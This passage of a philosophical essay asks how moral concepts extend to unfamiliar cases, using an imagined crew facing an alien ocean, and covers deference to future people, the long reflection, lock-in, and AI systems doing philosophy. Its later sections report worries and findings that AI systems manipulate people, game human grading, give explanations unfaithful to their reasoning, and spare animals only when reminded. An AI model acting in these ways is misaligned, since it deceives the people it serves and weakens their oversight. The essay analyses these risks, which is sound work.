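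He concludes that idealised selves are better treated as advisers than as a final authority, and that people have to choose which of them to trust. He admits that he hasn't fully explained how the choice could avoid being arbitrary. This is a serious gap, because the theory appealed to him partly as a way to explain how people can be mistaken about their own values. An explorer who is free to choose between the ecologist and the neuroscientist still needs to know what would make a choice bad.

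### Where the idealised selves agree

The theory may not need to choose one official way of improving a person. Carlsmith points out that his idealised selves might disagree about a great deal and still almost all reject a life spent eating bricks. If nearly all the ways of improving a person lead to the same judgement, she has a good reason to accept it without deciding which way is best. The ecologist and the neuroscientist would presumably agree that the crew should keep careful records and shouldn't destroy the ocean for fun.

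Suppose the crew could consult 100 idealised selves, and 97 of them opposed drilling for souvenirs while 52 opposed the barrier. The near-consensus on drilling would be a useful guide, but the split over the barrier would suggest that the crew's present values don't settle that question. The results also depend on which selves the crew consults, since selves who all learned ecology first might unanimously oppose the barrier. Agreement is most useful as a guide when the selves differ as much as possible in what they learned and in what order.

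The selves' agreement is also weaker evidence if they share a blind spot. All 100 began as members of the same crew, with the same concepts. If they all permit a probe because none of them has thought about what it does to the ocean, their agreement is little better evidence than one self's opinion.

Yudkowsky suggests treating warnings and recommendations differently. He imagines that our very distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. (He soon came to think this rule might not belong in the starting procedure.) Similarly, if idealised selves gave the crew advice without an intelligible reason, the crew could heed a warning not to build the barrier but ignore a recommendation to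 dye the ocean blue.

This seems sensible when little is lost by stopping. It is harder to defend when patients need the medicine, because people who can't see the reason for not drilling would have to give up a great deal. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he thinks it should take less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer people into a particular one. By that rule, forbidding one barrier should take less agreement than forbidding all contact with the ocean, which would rule out almost everything the crew could do there.

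An explorer with no settled view has nothing to lose by following whatever the crew's idealised selves agree on. If they agree, she gains by listening, and if they don't, no answer is better than another. But this doesn't show that the whole crew should always follow them. An explorer who is already convinced that breaking up the ocean is terrible does have something to lose, because she might give up that conviction for the result of a procedure she had no strong reason to choose.

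How to interpret a lasting disagreement depends on what moral judgements are. For a realist, the split over the barrier means that some of the idealised selves are wrong, even if nobody can tell which. But on the theory that idealised attitudes make things valuable, there may be no fact beyond the 52–48 split that could make either side right. The right choice about the barrier would then be indeterminate, and the crew would still have to decide even if they learned everything about the ocean and themselves.

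## Should value judgements be left to future people?

The crew can't consult their idealised selves, because those selves don't exist. The crew could instead leave the decision about the barrier to future people, such as the colonists who may be living beside the ocean in three hundred years. If the crew resolved to accept whatever the colonists decide, they would be deferring. To defer is to adopt someone else's judgement because it is that person's, without having their reasons.

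The main argument for deferring is that later people have often had concepts that earlier people lacked. If doctors in 1940 had written a permanent rule about when a person is dead, they would have based it on heartbeat and breathing, and it would have worked badly for patients on ventilators. The crew's rules about killing may fit the ocean just as badly. Clever and sincere people can still make this kind of mistake. In an interview collected in MichaelA's (2020) *Quotes about the long reflection*, William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was deeply committed to morality and ahead of his time on many issues, but thought slavery was justified because some people couldn't live well without it.

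Later people aren't always wiser, though. In 1851, Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, 75 years after the Quakers of Philadelphia had forbidden their members to own slaves. If the crew defer to the colonists only for coming later, they may be deferring to people whose moral judgement is worse than their own.

### Ten thousand years of philosophy

MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity as a whole should put off its largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases. People first reach existential security, which he defines as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. People then begin the long reflection, in which they take their time to work out what they want. They set about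 achieving it only in the third phase. Ord wants them to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step, such as redesigning human biology, but he doesn't ask them to settle everything first.

In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is valuable. Since humanity could last for billions of years, he compared this long debate to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. He wanted people to settle as little as possible in advance, including the method of debate, and to begin with changes that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge and greater empathy.

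The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He points out that small local choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks it could fairly be called "world government". He also expects that people would get used to a static world of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the reflection might go on forever.

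*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson's real disagreement is about values, since he isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards. That may be true, but his objection doesn't depend on it, because people who care a great deal about present values also have reason to fear a pause that nobody can end.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker objects that the reflection might first require the very decisions it was supposed to examine. Removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power. Thinking well enough might require people to enhance their own minds, and finishing the project might require much longer lives. He also thinks that a group that expected to gain by settling the galaxy first would have a reason to break the pause, and that the others would know this.

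Stocker also doubts that philosophers work best in isolation from the world. Thucydides hoped to write a history that would last for all time, but he could write it only because he lived in a particular place and under particular pressures. The history of moral concepts supports this doubt. Brain death became a question because someone built a ventilator, and Farley's students found a pattern in jobs they had held. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a similar worry that restricting physical progress could undermine people's capacity for moral progress. Unlike the crew, who would have the ocean to observe, people in a world where little changed might refine their existing concepts for ten thousand years without meeting a case that calls for a new one.

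Supporters now describe the long reflection more loosely. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent post by one of MacAskill's colleagues, reports that Ord never meant it as an exact proposal. The post accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and predicts that AI systems will fit much of the thinking into a few years. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one kind of "viatopia", a stage from which a society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody there can yet say what that would be. His provisional list of its features includes material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, many open options, and debates in which better arguments win out over time.

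This largely avoids Hanson's objection, because people can work towards these things without stopping everything else. But to design debates in which better arguments win, people need some idea of which arguments are better, and an argument that depends on an unfamiliar concept may sound like nonsense to them.

### Would the later reasoners agree?

The colonists may not reach a single answer for the crew to adopt. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it is unlikely that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the right view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

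MacAskill and Moorhouse don't find it very reassuring that people agree about a good deal today. People with different aims all want health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. A hedonist and someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants will both support curing a disease. But if they had much more power, the hedonist might produce lives of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly wanted anything, and the other would see little good in those lives. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

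MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument applies whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, they think the correct view would probably strike most people as weird and alien. People might learn it and not act on it, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If morality depends instead on each person's idealised attitudes, they see no reason to expect different people to reach the same conclusions on reflection. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had, and on this view only their own preferences could settle that.

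Learning a concept may change people more than the realist half of the argument assumes. If McDowell is right that nobody can master a thick concept without seeing its point, people who came to understand what matters in the ocean would already be partway to caring about it. People could still refuse to learn such concepts, as a mining company might if it expected to lose the drilling rights as a result.

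MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose only a small minority reach the right view, perhaps as few as one person in a million. If most people want to fill the Milky Way with pleasant communities and the minority care about the total amount of welfare, the majority can have our galaxy and the minority all the others. Each side then gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. This is encouraging for the ocean, since only a few colonists would need to acquire the missing concept, provided the others would trade them the right to leave the ocean alone. But those few would need something to offer in return, and if a handful of people hold all the power, probably none of them will have the concept. Bargaining also invites threats. A colonist who cared nothing for the ocean could threaten to wall it off unless the people who did care gave him something.

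### The checking dilemma

If the colonists disagree, the crew have to choose whom to believe, and even a unanimous colony might have drifted. Suppose some of the crew hibernate for three hundred years. When they wake, the colonists tell them that the barrier would do no harm but that the crew's radio must go off at once. The reason involves a concept that nobody had when the crew went to sleep. The crew want to know whether the colonists understand the ocean better or have merely come to value different things. They face a dilemma:

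1. Either the colonists can justify their verdict in the crew's terms or they can't.
2. If they can, the crew can assess the justification, but it didn't need the new concept.
3. If they can't, the crew can't tell growth from drift.
4. So the crew can never confirm a verdict that really needs a new concept.

The second step is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because people may need a concept to find an answer without needing it to check that answer. Sixteenth-century mathematicians had a formula for solving equations such as *x*³ = 15*x* + 4, but for this equation it gives an expression containing the square root of −121, which most of them thought meaningless. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli published rules for calculating with such roots and showed that the expression equals 4. Someone who thinks these roots are nonsense can still check his answer, since 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 both equal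 64.

Some of the colonists' verdicts may be like this. Perhaps they noticed, using their concept, that the radio breaks the link between each of the ocean's slow patterns and the one before. The crew can confirm this with their old instruments, and if they already mind such a break, they have a reason to switch the radio off. The harder cases are verdicts the crew can't check with any concept they had when they went to sleep.

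### A record on cases we can judge

The crew could test the colonists on moral questions that the crew can answer itself and, if the colonists do well, trust them on the questions it can't. Patients often choose a surgeon this way, without being able to follow what she does.

How much the crew learn from a pass depends on how often people with worse values would also pass. Suppose the crew initially think the colonists' values are equally likely to have improved or drifted. If improved colonists would pass 95% of the time and drifted ones 90%, a pass raises the probability of improvement from 50% to about 51%. If drifted colonists would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises it to about 83%. Tests on familiar cases will often be closer to the first example, because two colonies with different definitions of killing can agree about every dog and every person and still disagree about the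 barrier.

The test can also fail people because their moral understanding is better than the testers'. If planters in 1851 had tested abolitionists on questions the planters considered settled, the abolitionists would have failed on slavery. The crew can leave out controversial questions, but that makes the test even easier to pass for colonists who have drifted.

The crew would have better evidence if the colonists told them something surprising that they could then confirm. The colonists might say that a joke the crew have told at dinner for years humiliates one of the engineers. The others ask her, and she says it does. After several discoveries like this, the crew would have good reason to think that the colonists notice wrongs the crew miss. They would know less about whether the colonists can also notice wrongs done to oceans.

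### Learning the concept afterwards

The dilemma also assumes that the crew's terms stay the same. The officials who rejected Carmita Wood's claim had no concept of sexual harassment, but someone could have taught it to them in an afternoon, and they could then have assessed a reason they couldn't have stated before. If the colonists can teach their concept, the crew can check even a justification that depends on it.

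Some lessons would take too long to teach. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. They add that an argument that would persuade someone after millions of years of thought may not move the priest at all in the time he has. He could still follow part of the explanation, since he presumably knew how it felt when a neighbour overheard a private conversation. That might convince him that privacy matters, but it wouldn't equip him to judge how much privacy people should give up to help the police.

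The crew should also worry that the lessons might convert them. An explorer who spends ten years learning to see the ocean as the colonists do may come to approve of whatever the colonists approve of. One check is whether people can learn the concept and still reject it, as many people do with "chaste". If some of the colonists' pupils can apply the new concept correctly and still argue against using it, the lessons have probably left their judgement intact. If the colonists say that anyone who disagrees can't have understood, their concept has the same fault as drapetomania, because nothing could count against it.

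### Fifty generations

If future people's concepts are too different from the crew's to explain in one step, people could explain them in smaller steps. Each generation could check the judgement of the next, whom it knows well and can argue with. The crew would trust their children, who would trust theirs, and so on until somebody had the concept needed to judge the ocean.

This plan's weakness is that errors accumulate. If each step independently has a 0.98 probability of being sound, the probability that fifty steps are all sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. For a 90% chance that all fifty are sound, each step would need a probability of about 0.998. Ten thousand years is roughly five hundred generations, and with one step per generation at 0.98, the chance that every step is sound is about one in 24,000. *What is existential security* argues similarly that a small yearly risk of catastrophe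 will almost certainly lead to one eventually if the risk never falls. A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* applies the point about accumulating errors to reasoning, and concludes that people have to keep testing their ideas in practice.

The steps may not be independent. If every generation uses the same method, they may all succeed or all fail, depending on whether the method is good. The chance that the whole chain is sound could then be much higher than 0.36, but a failure would be harder to detect because every generation would be checking with the same faulty method.

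More importantly, a chain can recover from a bad step. Suppose a generation with sound values has a 2% chance of passing on a serious error, and each later generation has a 10% chance of finding and fixing it. In the long run, errors and repairs balance. If *s* is the proportion of generations with sound values, then 0.02*s* = 0.10(1 − *s*), which makes *s* about 0.83. The fiftieth generation has roughly an 83% chance of being sound, and so does the five-hundredth. If the chance of repair is only 2%, the long-run figure falls to 50%, so a long chain depends more on later generations usually noticing mistakes than on no generation ever making one.

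The chance of repair may be low in the ocean's case. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that past societies gave up much of their cruelty because the victims persuaded, protested and went on strike. Neither chickens nor the ocean can do that. It is also hard to tell a repair from a new mistake, since a generation that discards a good concept will believe it is correcting its parents' error. It would help to keep the arguments for discarded views on record and to let communities that still hold them carry on. Even then, people can correct a judgement more easily than they can undo what it led them to do. If the tenth generation builds the barrier and the twelfth regrets it, the planet-wide patterns will still be gone.

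### What deference can't postpone

Correcting a mistake requires people who can recognise it and change course. In a state of lock-in, nobody can correct a society's values or institutions any longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds this idea too narrow, because rulers may be free to change course and never do so. He is more interested in events that could easily have gone otherwise and whose effects last about as long as civilisation does. He thinks several could happen within our lifetimes, and many of them would affect who makes value judgements later.

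If humans went extinct, other beings might still reason about moral questions. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no intelligent life evolved on Earth again, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Our moral questions may therefore be left to beings with very different concepts. Anyone who believes that later reasoners are always better placed to make value judgements has to say whether that includes these beings.

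Settlement could have similar effects. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first may keep them indefinitely. Letting the first to arrive keep them would favour the most powerful groups at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. On the ocean's planet, if the company that wants the medicine founds the colony, the colonists who decide about the barrier in three hundred years will have grown up in a town that drilling paid for, which may influence their decision.

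Those in power also shape the people who come after them. A government that is sure of only ten years in office may use them to secure another twenty, then use those to secure forty, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He also expects that people will be able to choose the values of many of the beings they create, and perhaps those of their own children. Max Planck thought science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. MacAskill suggests moral progress may work the same way. If so, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it will not produce the people most likely to think of something new.

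Lukas Gloor makes a related objection in an article that MichaelA quotes. If thoughtful and compassionate people who are willing to change their minds end up in control, most bad futures will already have been averted. The main danger is that such people never get control, and leaving moral questions to them does nothing to prevent that. He grants that keeping options open still has some value, partly because our descendants will know more.

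### Deferring, keeping options open and handing over power

An explorer who accepts the colonists' verdict on the radio can still change her mind later. For that to remain possible, the colony needs some people who still judge for themselves. If everyone adopted the judgement of the same advisers, nobody would be left to notice when the advisers are mistaken.

Until the colonists reach a verdict, the crew can't adopt it, but they can leave the decision open. That requires an undamaged ocean, good records, and some way of stopping the people who want to drill, but not trust in the colonists' judgement. Hanson's worry applies here, since an authority strong enough to stop the drillers may outlast its purpose. The crew could ban only acts that nobody can undo, and let the ban expire after thirty years unless a majority renews it. But an expiry date favours the drillers, who only have to win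 one renewal vote, just as requiring a consensus to end the ban would favour its defenders, who could keep it forever.

Giving the colonists control of the barrier is riskier, because their verdict then takes effect whether or not anyone else accepts it. Although MacAskill has some sympathy for moral realism, he said in 2018 that it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred to have them supply arguments while people made the judgements, and to transfer any decisions gradually. Someone who hands over power can still correct a mistake if the new holders serve limited terms, outsiders can see what they do, and somebody else can remove them. Those safeguards fail if the new holders choose the outsiders or bring up the next generation to want no change. So the crew might let a council of colonists decide about the barrier, but give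 it no control over the schools, the archives or the election of the next council.

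## Can AI systems extend moral concepts on our behalf?

The colonists won't be able to judge the barrier for another three hundred years, but the crew may already have an AI system on board. It could read all the expedition's logs and work through more comparisons in an afternoon than the crew could in a decade. The crew might ask it whether the barrier counts as killing, or whether the case needs a concept they don't have.

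In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems will constantly have to answer questions like this. (He works for the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name.) Engineers call a case "out of distribution" if it is unlike the data a system learned from, and Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy deals with the human version of this problem. People learn a concept such as honesty from a limited range of cases. To apply it to an unfamiliar case, philosophers adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. AI systems will meet many unfamiliar cases, because AI will change the world and because the systems will know things that people don't. If we want them to be honest in those cases, they will have to extend the concept of honesty themselves.

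Carlsmith says that to extend moral concepts on our behalf, an AI system must be able to do philosophy in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, and must actually do so. He expects very advanced systems to have the capability, since a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at working out how people would extend their concepts. He worries more about disposition, because a system might know exactly how we would extend "honesty" and still act on something else.

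He describes the philosophy he wants as "human-like" rather than "correct" because he doubts there is always a correct answer. For example, there may be several ways to extend our moral practices to the use of pigs in medical experiments, none of them objectively right, but we may still want an AI system to extend them in our way. If so, teaching it ethics would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

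This is a reasonable aim for questions about how people should live together, but it is less clearly right for the ocean. If robust realism is true, the human way of extending concepts could be wrong about the ocean, and a perfectly human-like system would make the same mistake. The standard of what humans would endorse on reflection also has the problem that idealised versions of the same person may disagree. Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different ways of doing philosophy, and treats this as part of the wider question of whose wishes an AI should follow.

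### Asking without steering

Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems must extend well is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when an emotional appeal is. A very capable system could predict and control people's reactions far better than a parent can with a child or an advertiser with a customer, and it would constantly face choices about influence that no human has faced. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction if AI systems ended up systematically manipulating people.

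The system could ask people what they count as manipulation, but Carlsmith gives several reasons why this may not work. There may be no time to ask. The case may be too complicated for any human to follow, for example if the system is influencing someone through a million other programs at once. Or the system may know that people will give opposite answers depending on how it presents the question, so it can't ask without steering them.

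The crew could easily end up in this last position. Suppose their AI system can predict that they will forbid the barrier if it compares the ocean's loss to amnesia, but permit the barrier if it compares the loss to the end of a conversation. Offering both comparisons doesn't fully solve the problem, because the crew's answer may also depend on the order of the comparisons and on the choice of these two over others. A human adviser has the same power to some extent, but she usually can't predict her listeners' answers as well.

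### When a philosophical mistake is permanent

Carlsmith doesn't think that AI systems have to get all of philosophy right. People make philosophical mistakes all the time, about whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person, and although some of these mistakes are very costly, life goes on. He thinks a mistake is catastrophic only if it sends us down the wrong path more or less permanently. The worst things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are also easy to recognise as wrong. In many other cases, a system that is unsure can ask. (He adds the suggestion about edge cases, that they often matter less.)

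He also rejects the idea that a concept must survive any amount of pressure before a system can safely use it. A system that tried to maximize honesty in the world would probably end up producing bizarre things that only technically count as honest. But a system that just avoids dishonesty as it works puts much less pressure on the concept, so its concept of honesty could differ slightly from ours and still lead it to behave honestly in the cases that matter.

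All this seems right for wrongs we already recognise. But a wrong we have no concept for is not easy to recognise, and a system that doesn't notice it has no reason to ask. Carlsmith is also concerned with mistakes that would ruin our civilisation's future. Building the barrier might not affect that future at all, but its effect on the ocean would be permanent.

For questions that can wait, he suggests that people first build systems that reliably don't turn against them, and then use those systems to learn how to build ones they can trust with subtler questions. He fears that questions about manipulation can't wait, because the systems that help with the research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

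### Wei Dai's criticism

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and AI safety, thinks Carlsmith underestimates how hard it is to train an AI system to do philosophy. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he says that this training depends on people writing examples and marking answers, which is slow and expensive, and that people's marks are not a reliable standard of truth. A very capable system could also find answers that get high marks without being good. Or it might seem competent at philosophy while missing an important part of what human philosophers do.

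Carlsmith agrees with Dai about what makes philosophy hard to grade. His essay says that in ethics "you never get any empirical feedback" of the kind that forecasters get by waiting to see what happens. But he thinks researchers could make progress by collecting examples of people reasoning well about new cases as they arise, making use of the fact that judging an argument is often easier than thinking of it, and looking inside systems to see how they reach their conclusions. They could also let a system reflect on its own values in a contained setting and study what it concludes. He and Dai disagree about whether these methods are likely to be good enough in time.

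Dai fears that AI systems will overtake people in most fields while lagging behind in philosophy, and that by then it will be too late to stop. One reply is that people would notice this weakness and refuse to hand over important decisions, just as they wouldn't employ a mathematician who couldn't do mathematics. But mathematicians can find the error in a bad proof, whereas people can disagree for centuries about whether a philosophical argument is bad. Dai sees one narrow way out, which is that the systems might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is dangerous.

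People also disagree about whether philosophy is a special case for AI. Dai has argued that we understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, so it would be suspicious if the same training worked equally well for both. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is itself a science, though not a natural one. If he is right, AI progress in science should largely carry over to philosophy. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that an AI system could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know philosophical truths, and that an upgraded version of today's models might be a wise and reflective decision-maker even if it left many philosophical questions unanswered.

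Dai's remaining objection is that much of human philosophy must be wrong, since philosophers contradict one another so often. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everybody, reproduce every tradition with all its errors, or find some compromise, and he finds none of these acceptable. Another commenter objects to treating balancing principles against intuitions as the human way of doing philosophy, because some philosophers reject that method. They might, for instance, give little weight to our intuitions about cases. That would matter a good deal for the ocean, because the intuitions we apply to it come from cases involving animals.

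Marking answers also creates a problem for new concepts. A Forethought podcast discusses the worry that selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. The first person to describe a missing concept might well sound weird, so if developers train systems to avoid sounding weird about ethics, they may train away the answers the crew are looking for. But most weird moral claims are wrong, so developers can't just stop selecting against them.

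### Concepts that splinter

A different proposal is to give AI systems an explicit method for extending concepts. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that learned the old definition of death, under which a person is dead once the heart stops. It arrests heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of failure "model splintering" and think it can happen to every concept outside mathematics, because other human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together but may not always do so.

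Similar failures already happen in machine learning. If every wolf in a set of training photographs stands on snow and every fox on grass, a program may learn only to tell white from green. One program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was really detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them.

The paper's remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept to new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. This gives a clear answer about the wolves, since the people who took the photographs knew which animals they meant. It doesn't give one about brain death, because the Harvard committee and Jonas each wanted to preserve a different part of the old meaning. To decide which of them preserved more, a system would have to know which part mattered most, and they disagreed about that. The same problem arises with the rival definitions of killing that differ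 on the barrier.

### A small, pale fellow

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, has since given a fuller account of how people handle unfamiliar cases. They notice that the situation is unfamiliar, select the concepts that describe it, and then weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He thinks large language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, are good at weighing concepts but bad at the first two steps. This matters because the description often determines the verdict. He points out that leaving out the central features can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal.

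In 2026 Armstrong tested this informally on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. In Armstrong's disguised version, a scientist defines human beings by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says this fellow is not a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener says the fellow fits the definition and it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked the model who was right.

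Claude sided with the second listener, arguing that being small, pale or slow doesn't stop anyone from being human. It recognised the resemblance to the story in which a plucked bird is used as a counterexample to Plato's definition of a human. It advised the first listener to find a similar counterexample, but didn't consider that he might already have one.

The answer illustrates Armstrong's point well, because Claude reasoned sensibly about a description it should have questioned. But it is one answer to one prompt, which Armstrong admits was misleading. He reports no comparison with people, many of whom would presumably also have pictured a man. Claude also had only the words to go on, while someone in the room would have seen the chicken. So the test shows that a capable model can accept a misleading description, but not how often this happens or whether models are worse at this than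 people.

The failure would matter on the ocean's planet because an AI system there would learn about the ocean mostly from the crew's logs. If the crew recorded the closing of the gel as a "probe reflex", the system may build an excellent argument on the assumption that it is a reflex. Giving the system the raw measurements too would help, but it would still need to identify "reflex" as the crew's choice of word.

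Armstrong's first step would be useful by itself, because a system that noticed an unfamiliar case and stopped to ask would be safer than one that carried on. But his second step selects from the concepts the system already has. When the right concept is missing, the most the system can do at that step is report that none of its descriptions fits well, and someone still has to think of a new concept. Armstrong also grants that the research is risky, because a system that learned to generalise values well would probably become more capable in other ways.

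### Can new preferences be stated in old words?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that continually retraining highly autonomous AI systems as people's values change won't be enough, although he thinks fixed values are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. His reasons include that facts about what people prefer don't establish what they ought to prefer, and that some human values have no common measure. The most relevant here is what he calls the extended frame problem, that AI systems change the world in ways that alter what our value words mean. If so, "retraining on new preference data does not solve the problem", because people express the new preferences in the old vocabulary.

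He gives the example of transparency. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Transparency could now mean explaining clearly or explaining faithfully, and the original training provides no way to distinguish the two. The meaning of consent may split in the same way. People who have grown fond of an assistant may approve of things they would otherwise have refused, in which case their agreement is explicit but perhaps not free.

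Both examples show that the old vocabulary can do more than Spizzirri suggests. He explains the new distinctions in words people already had, such as "clear", "faithful" and "trust", and readers can easily follow him. People usually revise their moral vocabulary this way. If the old vocabulary could never lead to a new concept, people could not have acquired the concepts of sexual harassment or genocide.

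His argument is stronger for the kind of data that developers often use, which records which of two answers a person preferred. If raters compare pairs of equally clear explanations, one faithful and one not, those who can't tell them apart will choose the faithful one about half the time. If 5% of the raters know how to check and always choose the faithful explanation, the overall share rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. In 10,000 comparisons, that is about 250 more choices than chance would predict, which is five times the typical random variation. So new preference data can carry a new distinction only if some of the raters have already drawn it, however many comparisons developers collect.

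Farley's students had much richer material. They told long stories, asked each other questions, and could object when someone else described their experience badly. An AI system that took part in conversations like that might learn a new concept from people who were still forming it, and perhaps help them form it. Spizzirri says that ordinary retraining only replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". He thinks the solution is a system whose whole framework of values can change through its dealings with others.

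That phrase seems too harsh, since human institutions also work with definitions that stay fixed between revisions. The federal guidelines on harassment did not change every day, but officials could still widen them. The people revising an AI system likewise need to be able to add a concept, not just adjust how the system applies the old ones. If a system revised its own framework continuously, its values could drift, and its developers would face the checking dilemma each time it introduced a concept they didn't understand. Spizzirri regards it as an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

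### What experiments have found

Few of the many tests of moral judgement in language models involve unfamiliar beings. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes the closest one, a benchmark called MORU that scores moral reasoning under uncertainty on 16 dimensions and includes questions about novel entities and the welfare of AI systems. When the researchers took a model already trained in compassion and trained it further on general helpfulness, its scores for epistemic humility and for acknowledging sentience each fell by 50 points. This suggests that a disposition useful for strange cases can be lost as a side effect of training for something else. But the English version has only 67 questions, so the score for a single dimension may depend on very few of them. The difference between kinds of further training also disappeared when the researchers added Malay and Hindi versions.

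Models' moral judgements are not very stable even on familiar cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports an experiment with 60 emotionally charged pictures and stories that were irrelevant to the moral question. Adding them shifted models' judgements by over 30%, even in unambiguous cases. People are also open to such influences, and studies of how smells and noise affect human judgement inspired the experiment. Still, a crew that wanted a model's advice about the barrier would have to check that the advice didn't depend on irrelevant material in the file.

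Models seem largely to reproduce existing human attitudes to animals. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) compared 17 models and found that they could usually recognise statements that discriminate against animals but often treated those statements as morally acceptable. They judged the use of animals for meat wrong 28% of the time, for leather 30% and for fur 49%. The gap between leather and fur seems to reflect which campaigns have persuaded people, since it is hard to explain by what happens to the animals.

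Training can make a model apply a moral theory more consistently. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 ambiguous scenarios and rewarded models for reasoning in line with a given theory. On scenarios outside the training set, the score for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology (ethics based on duties). This is good evidence that a model can apply a framework to new cases. But the researchers supplied the framework, and someone would still have to tell a utilitarian model what counts as welfare in an ocean.

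Other results support Carlsmith's worry about disposition. In *HarvestBench* (2026), nine models made 7,201 decisions in a simulation where sparing an animal could require giving something up, such as fuel. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals, and GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. When the researchers removed the mention of moral expectations from the instructions, models almost always ran the animals over. They also ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were partly protecting property. A model that spares animals only when someone reminds it about morality would do little to prevent wrongs that nobody has thought to mention.

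A model's explanations may not reveal its disposition either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated models' explanations on a scale of moral development where most human adults reach stage 4. The explanations clustered at the highest stages regardless of model size, and some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so one thoughtful reply may not express any stable view.

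These experiments don't test whether a model can form a moral concept that people lack, and it is hard to see how anyone could grade such a test. But researchers could test a model on a concept that people once lacked. They could train it only on text from before 1970, then give it the stories that Farley's students told, mixed with unrelated complaints about work. If the model picked out what the stories had in common and explained why it was wrong, that would be decent evidence of the ability the crew need, provided no later text had leaked into its training data.

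Even so, the stories already contain complaints, which the crew's logs lack. A harder test would give the model only personnel records showing who resigned, when, and whom they had worked for. A model that detected that women kept leaving certain bosses, and flagged those bosses' conduct for investigation, would be much closer to what the crew need.
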